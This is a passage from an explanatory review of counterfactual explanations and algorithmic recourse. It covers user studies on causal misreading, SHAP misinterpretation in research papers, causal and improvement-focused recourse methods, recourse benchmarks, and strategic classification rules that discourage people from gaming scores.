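Action answers about the degree and the sector did not differ significantly between the groups, probably because the control group already recommended both. The differences came from the other seven factors, including the plant, the watch and the penthouse. The explanations therefore mainly changed people's advice about the factors there was least reason to recommend. The overall effect was small. The explanations and predictions accounted for about 3% of the variation in answers, and Tešić and Hahn considered the experiment too small to be reliable on its own.

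### Telling people that it is only a correlation

The second experiment had 271 participants in six groups of about 45. Three groups repeated the first experiment, and the other three did the same but also read a warning. For people who saw explanations, the warning began "AI systems learn correlations in data". It added that a factor correlated with a higher salary need not cause one, and that the explanations described only the correlations the AI had found. The warning appeared on its own page, and participants saw a reminder before they answered the questions. The control group, who read nothing about AI, got a general warning that correlation does not imply causation.

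People who saw the explanations without the warning again gave the highest Action answers. The warning lowered these answers (p = .01) to about the level of people who saw only the prediction. Tešić and Hahn conclude that a short message can counteract the effect of the explanations.

However, the warning did not return people's answers to what they would have been without the AI. In this larger experiment, the prediction alone also made people more willing to recommend the changes, and the warning did not significantly reduce that effect (p = .39). People who read both the explanations and the warning still gave higher Action answers than either control group. Some of this remaining difference may be reasonable, because a correlation is some evidence of a cause, though weak. The experiment had no correct answer to compare with, so it cannot show how large a difference the evidence would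 justify.

A lender who wanted to copy this remedy would also have to present it as Tešić and Hahn did, on a separate page followed by reminders, because a sentence at the bottom of a refusal letter is much easier to miss.

These results may not hold for real decisions. Tešić and Hahn made up the AI system and its explanations, and a real model is unlikely to change its prediction both for an office plant alone and for a haircut alone. All nine explanations implied that the factor went with higher pay, so some participants may have taken them as a hint about what to answer. The recommendations were for an imaginary friend, and participants did not have to spend their own money to follow them. The participants were members of the public, so the results may not apply to people who work with statistics.

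Tešić and Hahn raise two ideas that they did not test. They expect the effect to be at least as large on topics less familiar than salaries, since the explanations increased Action answers even for factors that people thought were poor predictors. They also suggest that an explanation with several changes might have less influence than their one-factor explanations, because people find simple explanations more convincing.

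### Liking an explanation and understanding the model

Other experiments have examined whether counterfactual explanations help people understand the AI itself. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) asked 127 people to predict the decisions of a simulated app that estimates whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five inputs, including the person's weight and the number of units drunk. Participants first judged 40 cases with feedback after each one, then another 40 without feedback.

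One group's feedback included counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another group read what the researchers call causal explanations, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A third group learned only that he was over the limit.

The counterfactual group answered 63.6% of the cases correctly, the causal group 61.4% and the group without explanations 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual group and the group without explanations was statistically significant. People nevertheless found counterfactual explanations much more satisfying and trustworthy than causal ones. Average trust scores were 26.2 for counterfactual explanations, 20.2 for causal ones and 23.1 for no explanation.

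Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, found a similar pattern in four experiments with 731 people, using the alcohol task and a less familiar one about chemical safety. Participants judged counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones, but they did not predict the AI's decisions any more accurately with them. When participants made their own decisions, counterfactual explanations improved their accuracy more than causal ones did.

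This is good news as long as the model's inputs are causes. They are in the alcohol task, where drinking less lowers a person's blood alcohol, so these studies can't show whether people see causes that are not there. But they do show that user ratings are a poor way to choose between explanations. A company that relied on ratings would tend to choose counterfactual explanations over causal ones, even though Tešić and Hahn found that counterfactual explanations encourage people to recommend useless actions.

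Letting people experiment with the explanations may not help either. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026), gave 64 non-experts a tool that generated counterfactual explanations of a model. Some could choose which inputs the tool could change and how much each one counted, while for others these settings were fixed or varied at random. Those with control explored a wider range of explanations than those with fixed settings, but they understood the model no better and reported the most frustration. Those with fixed settings were the most likely to think they understood it. The study did not measure what participants believed about causes in the real world.

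Only 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations included any test with users, according to a review cited by Warren and colleagues.

### How researchers read their own models

Many researchers who use these methods make similar mistakes, even though they should understand what the methods mean better than the public does. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. LIME approximates a complex model near one case with a simple weighted sum. Human reviewers and a language model assessed each paper, and the researchers then resolved any disagreements.

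They found that 42.5% of the papers, about 77, treated facts about the model as facts about the real outcome. One paper they cite used SHAP to identify what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and based its recommendations to managers on the results. The rate was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies it was over half among the rest. However, the count includes papers that claimed only that an input and the outcome were associated in the data, so the share that inferred causes may be lower.

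Wang and colleagues also tested how often such conclusions would be right. They simulated 81 datasets, trained an accurate model on each and compared the explanations with the true relationships. The explanations were often right on average about the direction and relative importance of the inputs, but some were badly wrong even though the model predicted well. The main reason was that inputs were correlated, which allows equally accurate models to rely on different inputs. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether several good models give the same explanation.

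This check is useful but cannot detect every problem. The simulations calculated the outcome directly from the inputs, so no input was an effect of the outcome. In the college example, however, any accurate model given both practice and the test score will rely partly on the score. The models would agree with each other, even though getting hold of the test questions would not make an applicant more skilled.

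*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists misreadings that have appeared in published papers, but does not count how often they occur. One is that an input with a higher attribution matters more for the phenomenon being modeled. Another is that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution, which is generally false even as a claim about the model.

Nobody seems to have published a similar count for medical papers that use SHAP. The nearest evidence comes from reviews of medical studies that mostly used older statistical models, whose predictor weights researchers can misread in the same way. *Prediction or causality?* (Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2021) examined 180 observational studies from leading journals in six medical fields. Of the 47 prediction studies, 14 interpreted predictors as causes, and such studies often suggested changing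 those predictors to improve patients' prospects. One study developed a dementia risk score and concluded that a higher body mass index was protective, which could lead readers to think that obesity is good for them.

Expertise may help, although the evidence is only a correlation. Ramspek and colleagues found some confusion between prediction and causation in 15% of the papers with an author from an epidemiology department, compared with 32% of the others.

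*Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature* (Romo, Barcellini and colleagues, 2025) found higher rates in a narrower field, the treatment of drug-resistant tuberculosis. Of 30 studies with a predictive question or method, 15 interpreted predictors as causes and 19 proposed interventions to change them. Some of these studies chose variables by how well they predicted the outcome but never clearly stated their aim. If the aim was to find causes, the mistake was in the method rather than the interpretation.

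Romo and colleagues also describe how, early in the Covid pandemic, researchers misread estimates from predictive studies as evidence that smoking protected people from infection. The misreading led to fruitless research on nicotine and may have increased tobacco use.

Some recent medical papers include explicit warnings. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* (2026), whose models predict the chance of a live birth after fertility treatment, cautions that a high SHAP value for an input is not evidence that changing the input would change that chance. Such warnings may work on readers of research too. A team at the University of Pennsylvania studied social science papers whose data came from a single point in time, which generally cannot establish causes. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences*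 (2026), 46% of 194,631 such papers used causal language in their titles or abstracts, and in an experiment with 1,105 people, readers often took this language as a sign of causal evidence. The team's web page, the University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License*, adds that the effect was weaker when the abstract clearly labelled the study's design.

A paper can warn that a model's highest-ranked inputs may not be causes and still use the ranking to look for things to change. *An AI-driven model for risk stratification and prototype intervention mapping* (2026) presents a model that predicts the risk of mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory and thinking that can precede dementia. The paper states that walking speed, one of the highest-ranked inputs, is a predictor, not a proven cause. It also describes a module that matches inputs people can change, such as walking speed, with interventions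 from existing guidelines. Those guidelines may be well founded, but a high SHAP value gives no reason to expect that making someone walk faster will protect their memory.

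## What must be known to give advice that reverses a decision?

When people follow an explanation as advice, their actions may change inputs that were held fixed in the explanation. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore search for an action to take rather than a set of input values to reach. Their method, causal recourse, uses a structural causal model to work out the consequences of each possible action, then recommends the one that leads to acceptance and requires the least effort.

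### From the nearest profile to the cheapest action

For a person with inputs x and a model h, causal recourse solves

minimise cost(a; x), subject to h(x(a)) = accept and a ∈ A(x)

Here a is an action such as do(salary = $85,000), A(x) is the set of actions open to this person, and x(a) is the profile they would have afterwards. Ustun and colleagues used x + a instead of x(a), so only the chosen inputs changed in their formula. In causal recourse, x(a) is a structural counterfactual, so the action also changes everything downstream of it. The condition still concerns only the model's decision, not whether the person becomes more likely to repay.

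In the paper's first example, a lender accepts anyone for whom

salary + 5 × bank balance ≥ $225,000

Suppose a lender approves applicants whose salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000. An applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank has a total of $200,000. According to a counterfactual explanation, the applicant needs either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose also that people looking for a home save 30% of their salary, so that balance = 0.3 × salary + noise. This applicant's noise, inferred from their current salary and balance (a step called abduction), is $2,500. Each extra dollar of salary now adds 30 cents to the balance and raises the lender's total by 1 + 5 × 0.3 = $2.50. The applicant therefore needs a raise of only $10,000, not the $25,000 given in the explanation, because a salary of $85,000 brings the balance to $28,000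 and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

The equation doesn't include the time it takes to save the extra $3,000. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, criticises existing work on causal recourse for leaving out such delays, which can make an action much less useful to someone who needs the loan soon.

In the other example, the explanation recommends a change that achieves nothing. A farming team wants a higher predicted yield from its rice paddy, and its main choice is the location. A counterfactual explanation recommends a higher site with everything else the same, but the temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude. If the model's prediction rises as much for 100 metres of altitude as for 1°C of warmth, moving uphill leaves the prediction unchanged.

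Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) give a similar numerical example in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*. A lender approves a loan if income exceeds spending by at least 1, and an applicant earns 1 and spends 0.5. If spending stayed the same, an extra 0.5 of income would be enough. But if the applicant spends half of any extra income, the gap between income and spending grows only to 0.75, and the lender refuses again. The increase needed is 0.5/(1 − α), where α is the share of extra income that the applicant spends. This is 1 when α = 0.5, and if the applicant spends all the extra income, no raise is enough.

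Karimi and colleagues prove that, apart from rare exceptions, changing the inputs in a counterfactual explanation produces the profile it describes only if those inputs have no effect on any others. In the loan example, the bank balance doesn't affect any other input, but the salary does. A person can sometimes keep the other inputs the same, as the farmers could by building a heated greenhouse, but that is a further action that takes money or effort.

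How someone changes an input also matters. The intervention do(balance = $30,000) cuts the link between salary and savings. An applicant who borrows $5,000 from relatives keeps that link, because they go on saving 30% of their salary. Karimi and colleagues therefore allow actions that add to a variable as well as actions that set it to a fixed value. They also distinguish what a person can set directly from what can change only as a result of other changes. For example, a person can't choose a better credit score, but their score may improve when their savings grow.

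Causal recourse was tested on records of German borrowers, using an assumed causal graph and equations fitted by linear regression. The credit model had classed a 32-year-old man as a risky customer for a loan of $1,938 over 24 months. The nearest accepted profile was the same man at 38. Causal recourse recommended that he wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By the paper's measure, this takes 42% less effort than waiting until he is 38. Across 50 rejected people, the older approach recommended actions that required on average 39% more effort than causal recourse when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. These differences depend on the assumed causal model, and nobody carried out the advice.

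### When nobody knows the equations

Lenders rarely know the true causal model. Karimi and colleagues accept this objection but reply that it applies to any method that recommends actions. Advice taken straight from a counterfactual explanation also relies on a causal model, in which either no input affects another or people can keep the affected inputs fixed without effort. That model is usually wrong, and its simplicity can make the advice look more certain than it is.

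Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that if the inputs a person changes affect other inputs, nobody can in general guarantee that the change will reverse the decision without knowing the true structural equations. No amount of data removes this limit, even from randomised trials, because different sets of equations can match all the data yet imply different effects of the same action on a particular person.

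An example from Plečko and colleagues can be applied to a training course followed by a test with a pass mark of 1. Suppose that without the course, people's scores are normally distributed around 0. In one possible world, the course adds 1 to everyone's score. In another, it changes a score of s to 1 − s. Because the original scores are symmetric around 0, scores with the course have the same distribution in both worlds, with an average of 1, and a randomised trial would give the same results. Yet an applicant who would score 0.5 without the course would pass with 1.5 after taking it in the first world, but would still score 0.5 and fail in the second.

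Even the true equations may not be enough for a guarantee, since a person's inputs sometimes fit several values of their noise.

Karimi and colleagues therefore aim for a high probability of acceptance and propose two ways to estimate it. Both need the causal graph and assume no hidden confounders, but neither needs the exact equations.

One way is to average over many possible equations. It assumes that each input is an unknown function of its causes plus normally distributed noise. A statistical technique called a Gaussian process weights the possible functions by how well they fit the records. Each action then has a range of possible results for this particular person, and the method looks for the cheapest action that satisfies

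E[h(X(a))] ≥ 0.5 + γ · SD[h(X(a))]

Here h is the model's output on a scale from 0 to 1, with acceptance at 0.5. E and SD are its mean and standard deviation over the possible results. A larger γ widens the safety margin, making the advice more reliable but harder to carry out.

The alternative is to use the average effect of an action among similar people:

E[h(X) | do(X_I = θ), X_N = x_N] ≥ threshold

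X_I are the inputs that the person sets to new values θ, and X_N are the other inputs that the action cannot affect, which keep the person's own values. Inputs downstream of the action vary as they would among people with the same X_N values who make the same change. This approach makes no assumption about the form of the equations and can be estimated from ordinary records, but it ignores the information about the person in their own downstream inputs.

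The researchers compared these approaches on simulated loan applications with seven variables, where they knew the true equations. Every method had the correct causal graph. The results for a simple linear lending model were:

| What the advice relied on | Share accepted after following it | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| The true equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| One linear guess at the equations | 19% | 15.4 |
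| One more flexible guess | 41% | 15.6 |
| An average over possible equations | 100% | 18.0 |
| The average effect in a subgroup | 94% | 23.7 |

Actions based on the single guesses required almost the same amount of change as those based on the true equations, but mostly failed. This is probably because the action requiring the least change takes a person only just past the cut-off, so even a small error leaves them on the wrong side. With a random forest as the lending model, the single guesses succeeded much more often, at rates of 94% and 92%. The subgroup approach requires larger changes because one action has to work for a range of people. It has an advantage when the noise does not simply add to the other causes. In a smaller simulation of that kind, it succeeded every time, compared with 95% of the time for averaging over equations.

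These results are good if the causal graph is correct. The experiments do not show what happens when the graph is wrong or leaves out a confounder, and a lender would have more trouble ruling out either problem.

### The person who reapplies has changed

A structural counterfactual keeps all of a person's unobserved circumstances fixed. But someone who follows advice reapplies weeks or years later, when some of those circumstances have changed. Karimi and colleagues suggest that the subgroup approach might suit such cases better. Plečko and colleagues argue that an exact counterfactual is often the wrong calculation, because recourse involves two decisions about the same person under partly different conditions.

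Their example is a student who fails an exam without having attended office hours. The university advises her to attend them and retake the exam in two weeks. Her score is

X + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

where X is 1 if she attends and 0 if not. The other three terms are unobserved, independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The pass mark is 1 and she scored 0. Had she attended before the first exam, she would have scored 1 and passed, so ordinary causal recourse treats the advice as certain to work.

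On the retake, her ability is the same but her stress and sleep are different. Given her first score, her second has a mean of 1 and a variance of 10/3 if she attends office hours, so her chance of passing is only 50%. Under the same equations, her chance is 29% if she ignores the advice and tries again. Attending therefore adds 21 percentage points, so a university that counted every pass on the retake as a success for its advice would greatly overstate the effect.

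The amount that carries over also changes what different people should do. Consider three applicants to the college from the earlier sections, all with a prediction of −1. Each applicant's noise is the gap between their test score and their practice, E − C. Let ρ be the correlation between this noise now and at the next application. The last three columns give the increase in practice that would bring an applicant's average prediction to 0:

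| Practice (C) | Test score (E) | ρ = 1 | ρ = 1/2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | −2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

If all the noise carries over (ρ = 1), everyone needs the same increase in practice. If none does (ρ = 0), the applicant with a surprisingly bad score can just reapply, while the one with a surprisingly good score needs twice that increase, because their good luck will not carry over. The subgroup approach corresponds to ρ = 0. Unless ρ = 1, an average prediction of 0 means only an even chance of acceptance, so a cautious adviser would recommend a larger increase.

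### Estimating what carries over

Most lenders' records show each applicant at a single point in time. To predict a second application from such records, Plečko and colleagues assume what they call post-recourse stability, which has two parts:

- For inputs that the action does not affect, the unobserved conditions stay exactly the same.
- For inputs that it does affect, lasting conditions such as ability stay the same, and passing ones such as sleep are drawn again from the same distribution as before, given the lasting ones.

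Under these conditions, an input depends on its causes in the same way before and after the advice, so the lender can look at people who already have the causes that the applicant would acquire.

These conditions can easily fail. If students sleep less and feel more stress before a retake, the average score of those who attend office hours might be −1 instead of 1. If people get better at a test by repeating it, the average would be above 1. The requirement about unaffected inputs is also hard to meet over a long period, since a borrower may lose a job or fall ill for reasons unrelated to the advice.

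Stability gives the spread of second results across people but not how one person's second result relates to their first. For this, the researchers use a copula, a function that describes how closely the ranks of two quantities go together. Its parameter τ is 1 if people keep exactly the same rank and 0 if their old rank says nothing about the new one. For each input downstream of the action, the calculation goes as follows:

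1. Find the applicant's rank among people with the same causes, for example the 30th percentile.
2. Draw many possible new ranks, which lie closer to the old one when τ is high.
3. Turn each new rank into a value, using people who have the causes that the applicant would have after the action.

The lender's model then scores each resulting profile, and the share it accepts is the applicant's estimated chance of success.

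One-time records are not enough to determine τ, so Plečko and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with several values of τ to see how much the answer depends on it. They did this with the records of 10,459 applicants for home equity credit, and the range of possible results for an applicant widened as τ fell from 1 to 0.7. A lender could use such a range to avoid promising applicants a result it cannot be sure of.

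Records of the same people before and after they act make it possible to estimate τ and to test whether the copula fits. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because a lender observes what happens when an applicant applies again, while what would have happened to that applicant in the past remains unobservable.

The researchers had to simulate these pairs from the home equity data. With 5,000 ordinary records and 500 pairs, their test behaved as it should when the copula was correct, and it usually detected the problem when the simulation raised everybody's rank. In that situation, they recommend predicting each new value directly from the person's old value, old causes and new causes. For linear equations with normal noise, they prove that with enough pairs this reduces the unexplained variance from σ², the level when using the new causes alone, to (1 − ρ²)σ², where ρ is the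 correlation between the old and new noise. A correlation of 0.8 would remove 64% of the unexplained variance.

Paired records also have a weakness, because people choose whether to follow advice. The method allows that choice to depend on facts in the records, but not on facts the records leave out. For example, if determined applicants are more likely both to follow the advice and to do well without it, and the records don't capture determination, the advice will look better than it is.

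### How often the advice works in tests

*Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison of recourse methods, leaves out most of these difficulties. It tests 27 methods on four datasets and four types of model, with at most 50 rejected cases for each combination. A method counts as successful if the model accepts the altered profile. The benchmark does not use a causal model to trace the consequences of an action, and lists support for such models as future work. A method can therefore score 100% even if nobody could reach the profiles it found. In the data on criminal defendants, for example, the methods could change a person's criminal history.

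Even by this lenient standard, several methods were unreliable. On the defendants' data, CFVAE, LARR and the original method of Wachter and colleagues all succeeded in 100% of cases with a linear model. With a neural network, CFVAE succeeded in only 38% of cases, LARR in 0% and the original method in 74%. Results also varied between datasets. On credit records, with the neural network, CFVAE succeeded in 100% of cases and LARR in 78%. A lender would have to test a method on its own model and data.

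Some methods aim to give advice that still works after the model changes. Ahmed and colleagues tested seven of them by training one neural network on a set of German credit records and another on a second set. The share of recommendations that still worked under the second network ranged from 34% to 100%, with four of the seven methods between 68% and 76%. LARR, which had failed completely on the defendants' data, scored 100%.

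Some methods also recommend more changes than necessary. In the defendants' data, two of them, ROAR and RBR, changed all seven inputs for every person, while others found an acceptable profile by changing one.

Advice can also fail because a particular person cannot follow it. A rule against recommending a younger age makes sense for everyone, but one applicant may have no way to earn more and another may need the full loan. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) studied such limits with simulated loan applications. Each applicant could change only a random selection of income, savings, loan amount and repayment period.

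They compared two methods. One searched for the best action using the true equations and accepted only realistic results, meaning profiles at least as common in the data as the person's original one. The other, iCARMA, is a neural network that learns to advise many people quickly, and it favours realistic results but does not require them.

| Inputs each person could change | Success with the true equations | Success with iCARMA | Realistic profiles with iCARMA |
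|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

Even with perfect causal knowledge, nearly half of the people who could change only two inputs had no realistic way to reverse the decision. iCARMA had the same problem despite its high success rate, because most of the profiles it found for these people were less common than the ones they started with.

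Asking people to rank the changes by difficulty, without ruling any out, had a milder effect. The success rate with the true equations stayed at 95.9%. But between 39% and 49% of people received advice that included a change they found hardest, compared with 61% when the method ignored their rankings. Such advice is useless to someone who cannot make that change. Budde and colleagues therefore recommend asking people, before calculating any advice, which changes they cannot make.

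The same limits can create differences between groups that an ordinary audit would miss. In the simulation, women already received recommendations that were harder to follow than men's when everyone could change all four inputs, and the gap grew when each person could change only two. Budde and colleagues also assigned each person a race at random, so race had no connection with finances. They then made white people much more likely to be able to change their income and savings, and non-white people more likely to be able to change only the terms of the loan. The difficulty of the recommendations then differed between the racial groups, and non-white women faced the hardest ones. The researchers made up these limits and preferences, so the size of such gaps among real applicants is unknown.

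## When does advice improve the person's situation and not only the score?

The methods in the previous section aim to change a model's decision. König and colleagues call this acceptance and distinguish it from improvement, a change in the actual outcome that the model predicts. An applicant who gets a loan has been accepted, but has improved only if they have become more likely to repay it. Gaming, as in the cough drops example, leads to acceptance without improvement.

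Knowing how the inputs affect each other does not prevent gaming. Causal recourse accounts for these links but not for an action's effect on the outcome. In the hospital simulation, suppressing symptoms takes a visitor 0.1 units of effort and getting vaccinated takes 0.5. Either action would get an unvaccinated visitor with a cough past the model, so causal recourse recommends suppressing the symptoms, which takes less effort, even when it uses the true causal equations.

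### Aiming at the outcome

König and colleagues propose improvement-focused causal recourse, which solves

minimise cost(a; x), subject to P(Y_after = 1 | do(a), x) ≥ q

Here x is the person's inputs before acting, Y_after is the outcome after acting, with 1 meaning favourable, and q is a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. Changing an input that does not cause Y takes effort without affecting Y, so the solution that takes the least effort never includes such a change. The search therefore needs to cover only the direct and indirect causes of Y, not symptoms or test scores.

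The college example shows how much more this can ask of someone. Suppose an applicant counts as skilled if Y is 0 or above. The applicant with C = −1 and E = −1 has these options:

| What the applicant does | Decision | Chance of being skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Rejected | 8% |
| Raises the test score by 2 | Accepted | 8% |
| Raises practice by 1 | Accepted | 50% |
| Raises practice by 2.2 | Accepted | 95% |

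Causal recourse treats the two middle options as equally good and picks the easier one. With q at 95%, the improvement-focused method recommends the last option, which requires more than twice as much practice, because someone with a prediction of exactly 0 has only an even chance of being skilled.

These figures come from the individual version of the method, which requires a full structural causal model. Abduction is harder here because nobody knows the person's present outcome. König and colleagues work out the effect of an action for each possible present outcome, then weight each result by how likely that outcome is given the person's inputs. Sometimes no action is good enough. In the hospital simulation, nothing a vaccinated visitor with a cough could do would give him a 95% chance of being free of infection, so he would get no advice from the method.

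The subgroup version makes the same assumptions as the subgroup approach to causal recourse, but it estimates how many people in the subgroup would have a favourable outcome if they all took the action. For vaccination, the subgroup might be people with the same postcode, which vaccination cannot affect. The estimate can't use a visitor's cough, because vaccination may change who coughs. In the college example, practice affects the only other input, so the subgroup is the whole population and the required increase in practice rises from 2.2 to 2.6.

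### Will the model notice the improvement?

Someone who improves still needs a favourable prediction to be accepted. König and colleagues require only improvement, because also requiring acceptance would rule out some easy and effective actions just because the model's prediction doesn't reflect their effect. They show that a good model's prediction will usually reflect the improvement.

If the model's scores are accurate probabilities and there are no hidden confounders, acting on a cause doesn't change the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. An applicant who reaches a profile by practising is then, on average, as likely to be skilled as people who had that profile all along. Gaming changes the relationship, because an applicant who has seen the test questions is less skilled than others with the same profile.

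The average score in a subgroup after an action on a cause therefore equals the share of the subgroup with a favourable outcome, which is at least q. Let t be the cut-off for acceptance and η the share of people accepted. Accepted people score at most 1 and rejected people at most t, so the average score is at most η + (1 − η)t. It follows that

η ≥ (q − t) / (1 − t)

With a cut-off of 0.5, a 95% chance of improvement guarantees at least a 90% chance of acceptance, but a 75% chance of improvement guarantees only 50%.

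The same reasoning suggests a simple fix for causal recourse. If causal recourse can recommend only actions on causes, and the subgroup's average score afterwards is at least 0.5, then at least half of the subgroup will have a favourable outcome.

Individual advice can run into a further problem, because a person's old record may contain information that their new one lacks. In an example from König and colleagues, a first input affects the outcome, which affects a second input. Each step passes on the value, with a 50% chance of adding 1, up to a maximum of 2. If someone's first input is 0 and their second is 2, both steps must have added 1, so raising the first input to 1 will bring the outcome to 2. But a model that has only the new inputs, 1 and 2, can't distinguish an outcome of 1 from an outcome of 2. König and colleagues suggest that the decision-maker use the old record, the action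 taken and the new record. A lender would then have to keep old applications and find out what each applicant had done.

### What the simulations found

König and colleagues compared their method with counterfactual explanations and causal recourse in four simulated settings, with 200 people in each of ten runs. Two settings are abstract and have three inputs each. In one, all three inputs are causes of the outcome, while in the other, two are causes and one is an effect. In the third setting, an employer uses programmers' experience, education and activity on GitHub, a code-sharing website, to predict whether they have senior-level skill. The fourth resembles a real Covid screening tool and includes vaccinations and symptoms such as fever.

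The table gives results for the individual versions of the two causal methods at a required confidence of 95%. For causal recourse, this means confidence that the person will be accepted. The column on refitted models shows how often following the advice also led to acceptance by other models trained on the same data with similar accuracy. Costs are comparable only within a setting.

| Setting | Method | Improved | Accepted | Accepted by refitted models | Average cost |
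|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three causes | Counterfactual explanation | 41% | 100% | 60% | 3.1 |
| | Causal recourse | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.4 |
| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.1 |
| Two causes, one effect | Counterfactual explanation | 17% | 98% | 67% | 2.3 |
| | Causal recourse | 23% | 100% | 73% | 2.2 |
| | Improvement-focused | 96% | 98% | 98% | 3.3 |
| Programmers | Counterfactual explanation | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.3 |
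| | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.1 |
| | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.2 |
| Covid | Counterfactual explanation | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.6 |
| | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.5 |
| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 95% | 2.0 |

The difference is clearest for the programmers. Both older methods recommended polishing their GitHub profiles, such as by uploading more code changes, which made nobody more skilled. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or more experience. Even when every input was a cause of the outcome, so that gaming was impossible, causal recourse led to a good outcome only about half the time, because it brings people just past the cut-off.

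Real improvement took the programmers about 100 times as much effort as gaming. This ratio depends on the effort values the researchers chose, 5 for each unit of experience or education and 0.0001 for each upload, but few people would dispute that getting a degree is harder than adding uploads to a profile.

Refitting the model does not always expose gaming. In the Covid setting, advice that improved nobody's situation still led to the desired prediction from nearly every refitted model, because those models learned from the same data and relied on the same symptoms. The next section covers the separate case of training on the records of people who have already gamed the model.

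The subgroup version was less reliable for the people who received the advice. In the Covid setting, 90% of them had a good outcome when the target was 95%, but only 61% did when it was 75%. König and colleagues explain that a subgroup can include people whom the model had already accepted. The estimate may be right for the whole subgroup but too optimistic for its rejected members, the only people who get advice.

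All these results assume correct causal knowledge, and the experiments did not test what happens when the causal graph is wrong. In the programming example, if writing public code makes people better programmers but the graph has that arrow reversed, the method would exclude the useful advice to write public code. The opposite error would be worse, because the method would recommend writing public code when it doesn't improve skill, and would give that advice a high probability of success.

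### Changing the model instead of the advice

Advice can't stop people from gaming their score if they find an easier way to raise it than improving their situation. Another remedy, from strategic classification (the study of decision rules that people adapt to), is to design the score so that improving is the best way to raise it.

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) gives the example of a teacher who grades a test and homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework alone. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying. But if the test has weight w and the homework 1 − w, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, cheating adds 3w and copying adds 3(1 − w). Studying therefore raises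 the grade most whenever the test counts for between a third and two thirds of it.

This doesn't always work. If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each mark, a student could get the same marks from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, and have 20 minutes left, so no weights would make studying worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if some rule that rewards higher marks can produce a given division of effort, a weighted sum can too. But the teacher has to know how much each activity adds to each mark.

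Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) prove in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that designing a rule that encourages improvement requires causal knowledge. A rule encourages improvement if the average outcome is higher after people respond to it than before. Suppose two variables are directly connected but nobody knows which affects the other, and a designer treats one as the outcome and lets people change only the other. If some rule can raise the outcome, the variable people change is the cause, and if no rule can, it is the effect. Under mild conditions, anyone who could always design rules that encourage improvement could therefore work out the direction of every arrow in a causal graph, which is generally impossible from records alone.

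It isn't always necessary to remove every input that is not a cause. Miller and colleagues analyse the same chain as in the college example, with a rule based only on the test score. If raising practice and the score together takes less effort than raising the score alone, applicants will do both. For instance, with one choice of effort levels that fits their formula, raising the score by 1 takes 0.625 units of effort alone but 0.5 when combined with 0.5 of extra practice. The rule then raises average skill by 0.5, although it ignores practice. Whether people game an input depends on how they can change it and how much effort that takes, as well as on the causal graph.

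*Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) makes a similar point with an invented car insurer that cannot observe how defensively its customers drive. Minivan drivers have fewer accidents because many are careful parents, so driving a minivan helps predict accidents, but buying one for the discount makes nobody safer. Owning a car has no direct effect on safety, but people who buy a new one drive more carefully to protect it. Getting a motorcycle licence helps a driver anticipate motorcyclists but also makes the driver more reckless, and the net effect is harmful.

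The insurer might want accurate predictions, safer customers or a correct estimate of each input's effect, and in this case each aim needs a different rule. If the insurer could see every cause of accidents, one rule would serve all three.

An insurer that doesn't know these effects can learn them by experiment. Shavit and colleagues propose rewarding one input at a time, each in a different group of customers, and comparing each group's outcomes with those of a group that gets no reward. Because the insurer sets the rule, this is an intervention, and it avoids the limits that Miller and colleagues found for learning from records alone. The insurer has to accept less accurate predictions during the experiment. The method works best when outcomes appear quickly, as with short-term credit, because each trial lasts until the outcomes are known.

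If the best rule for encouraging improvement ignores a good predictor, accuracy can be permanently lower. In the college example, the formula based on practice and the test score correctly classifies 83% of applicants as skilled or unskilled, compared with 75% for a rule based on practice alone. But suppose every rejected applicant then does just enough to pass, so the college accepts everybody under either rule. Under the original formula, the rejected applicants get hold of the test questions, and 50% of those accepted are skilled. Under the rule based on practice alone, they practise until C = 0, and 62.5% of those accepted are skilled.

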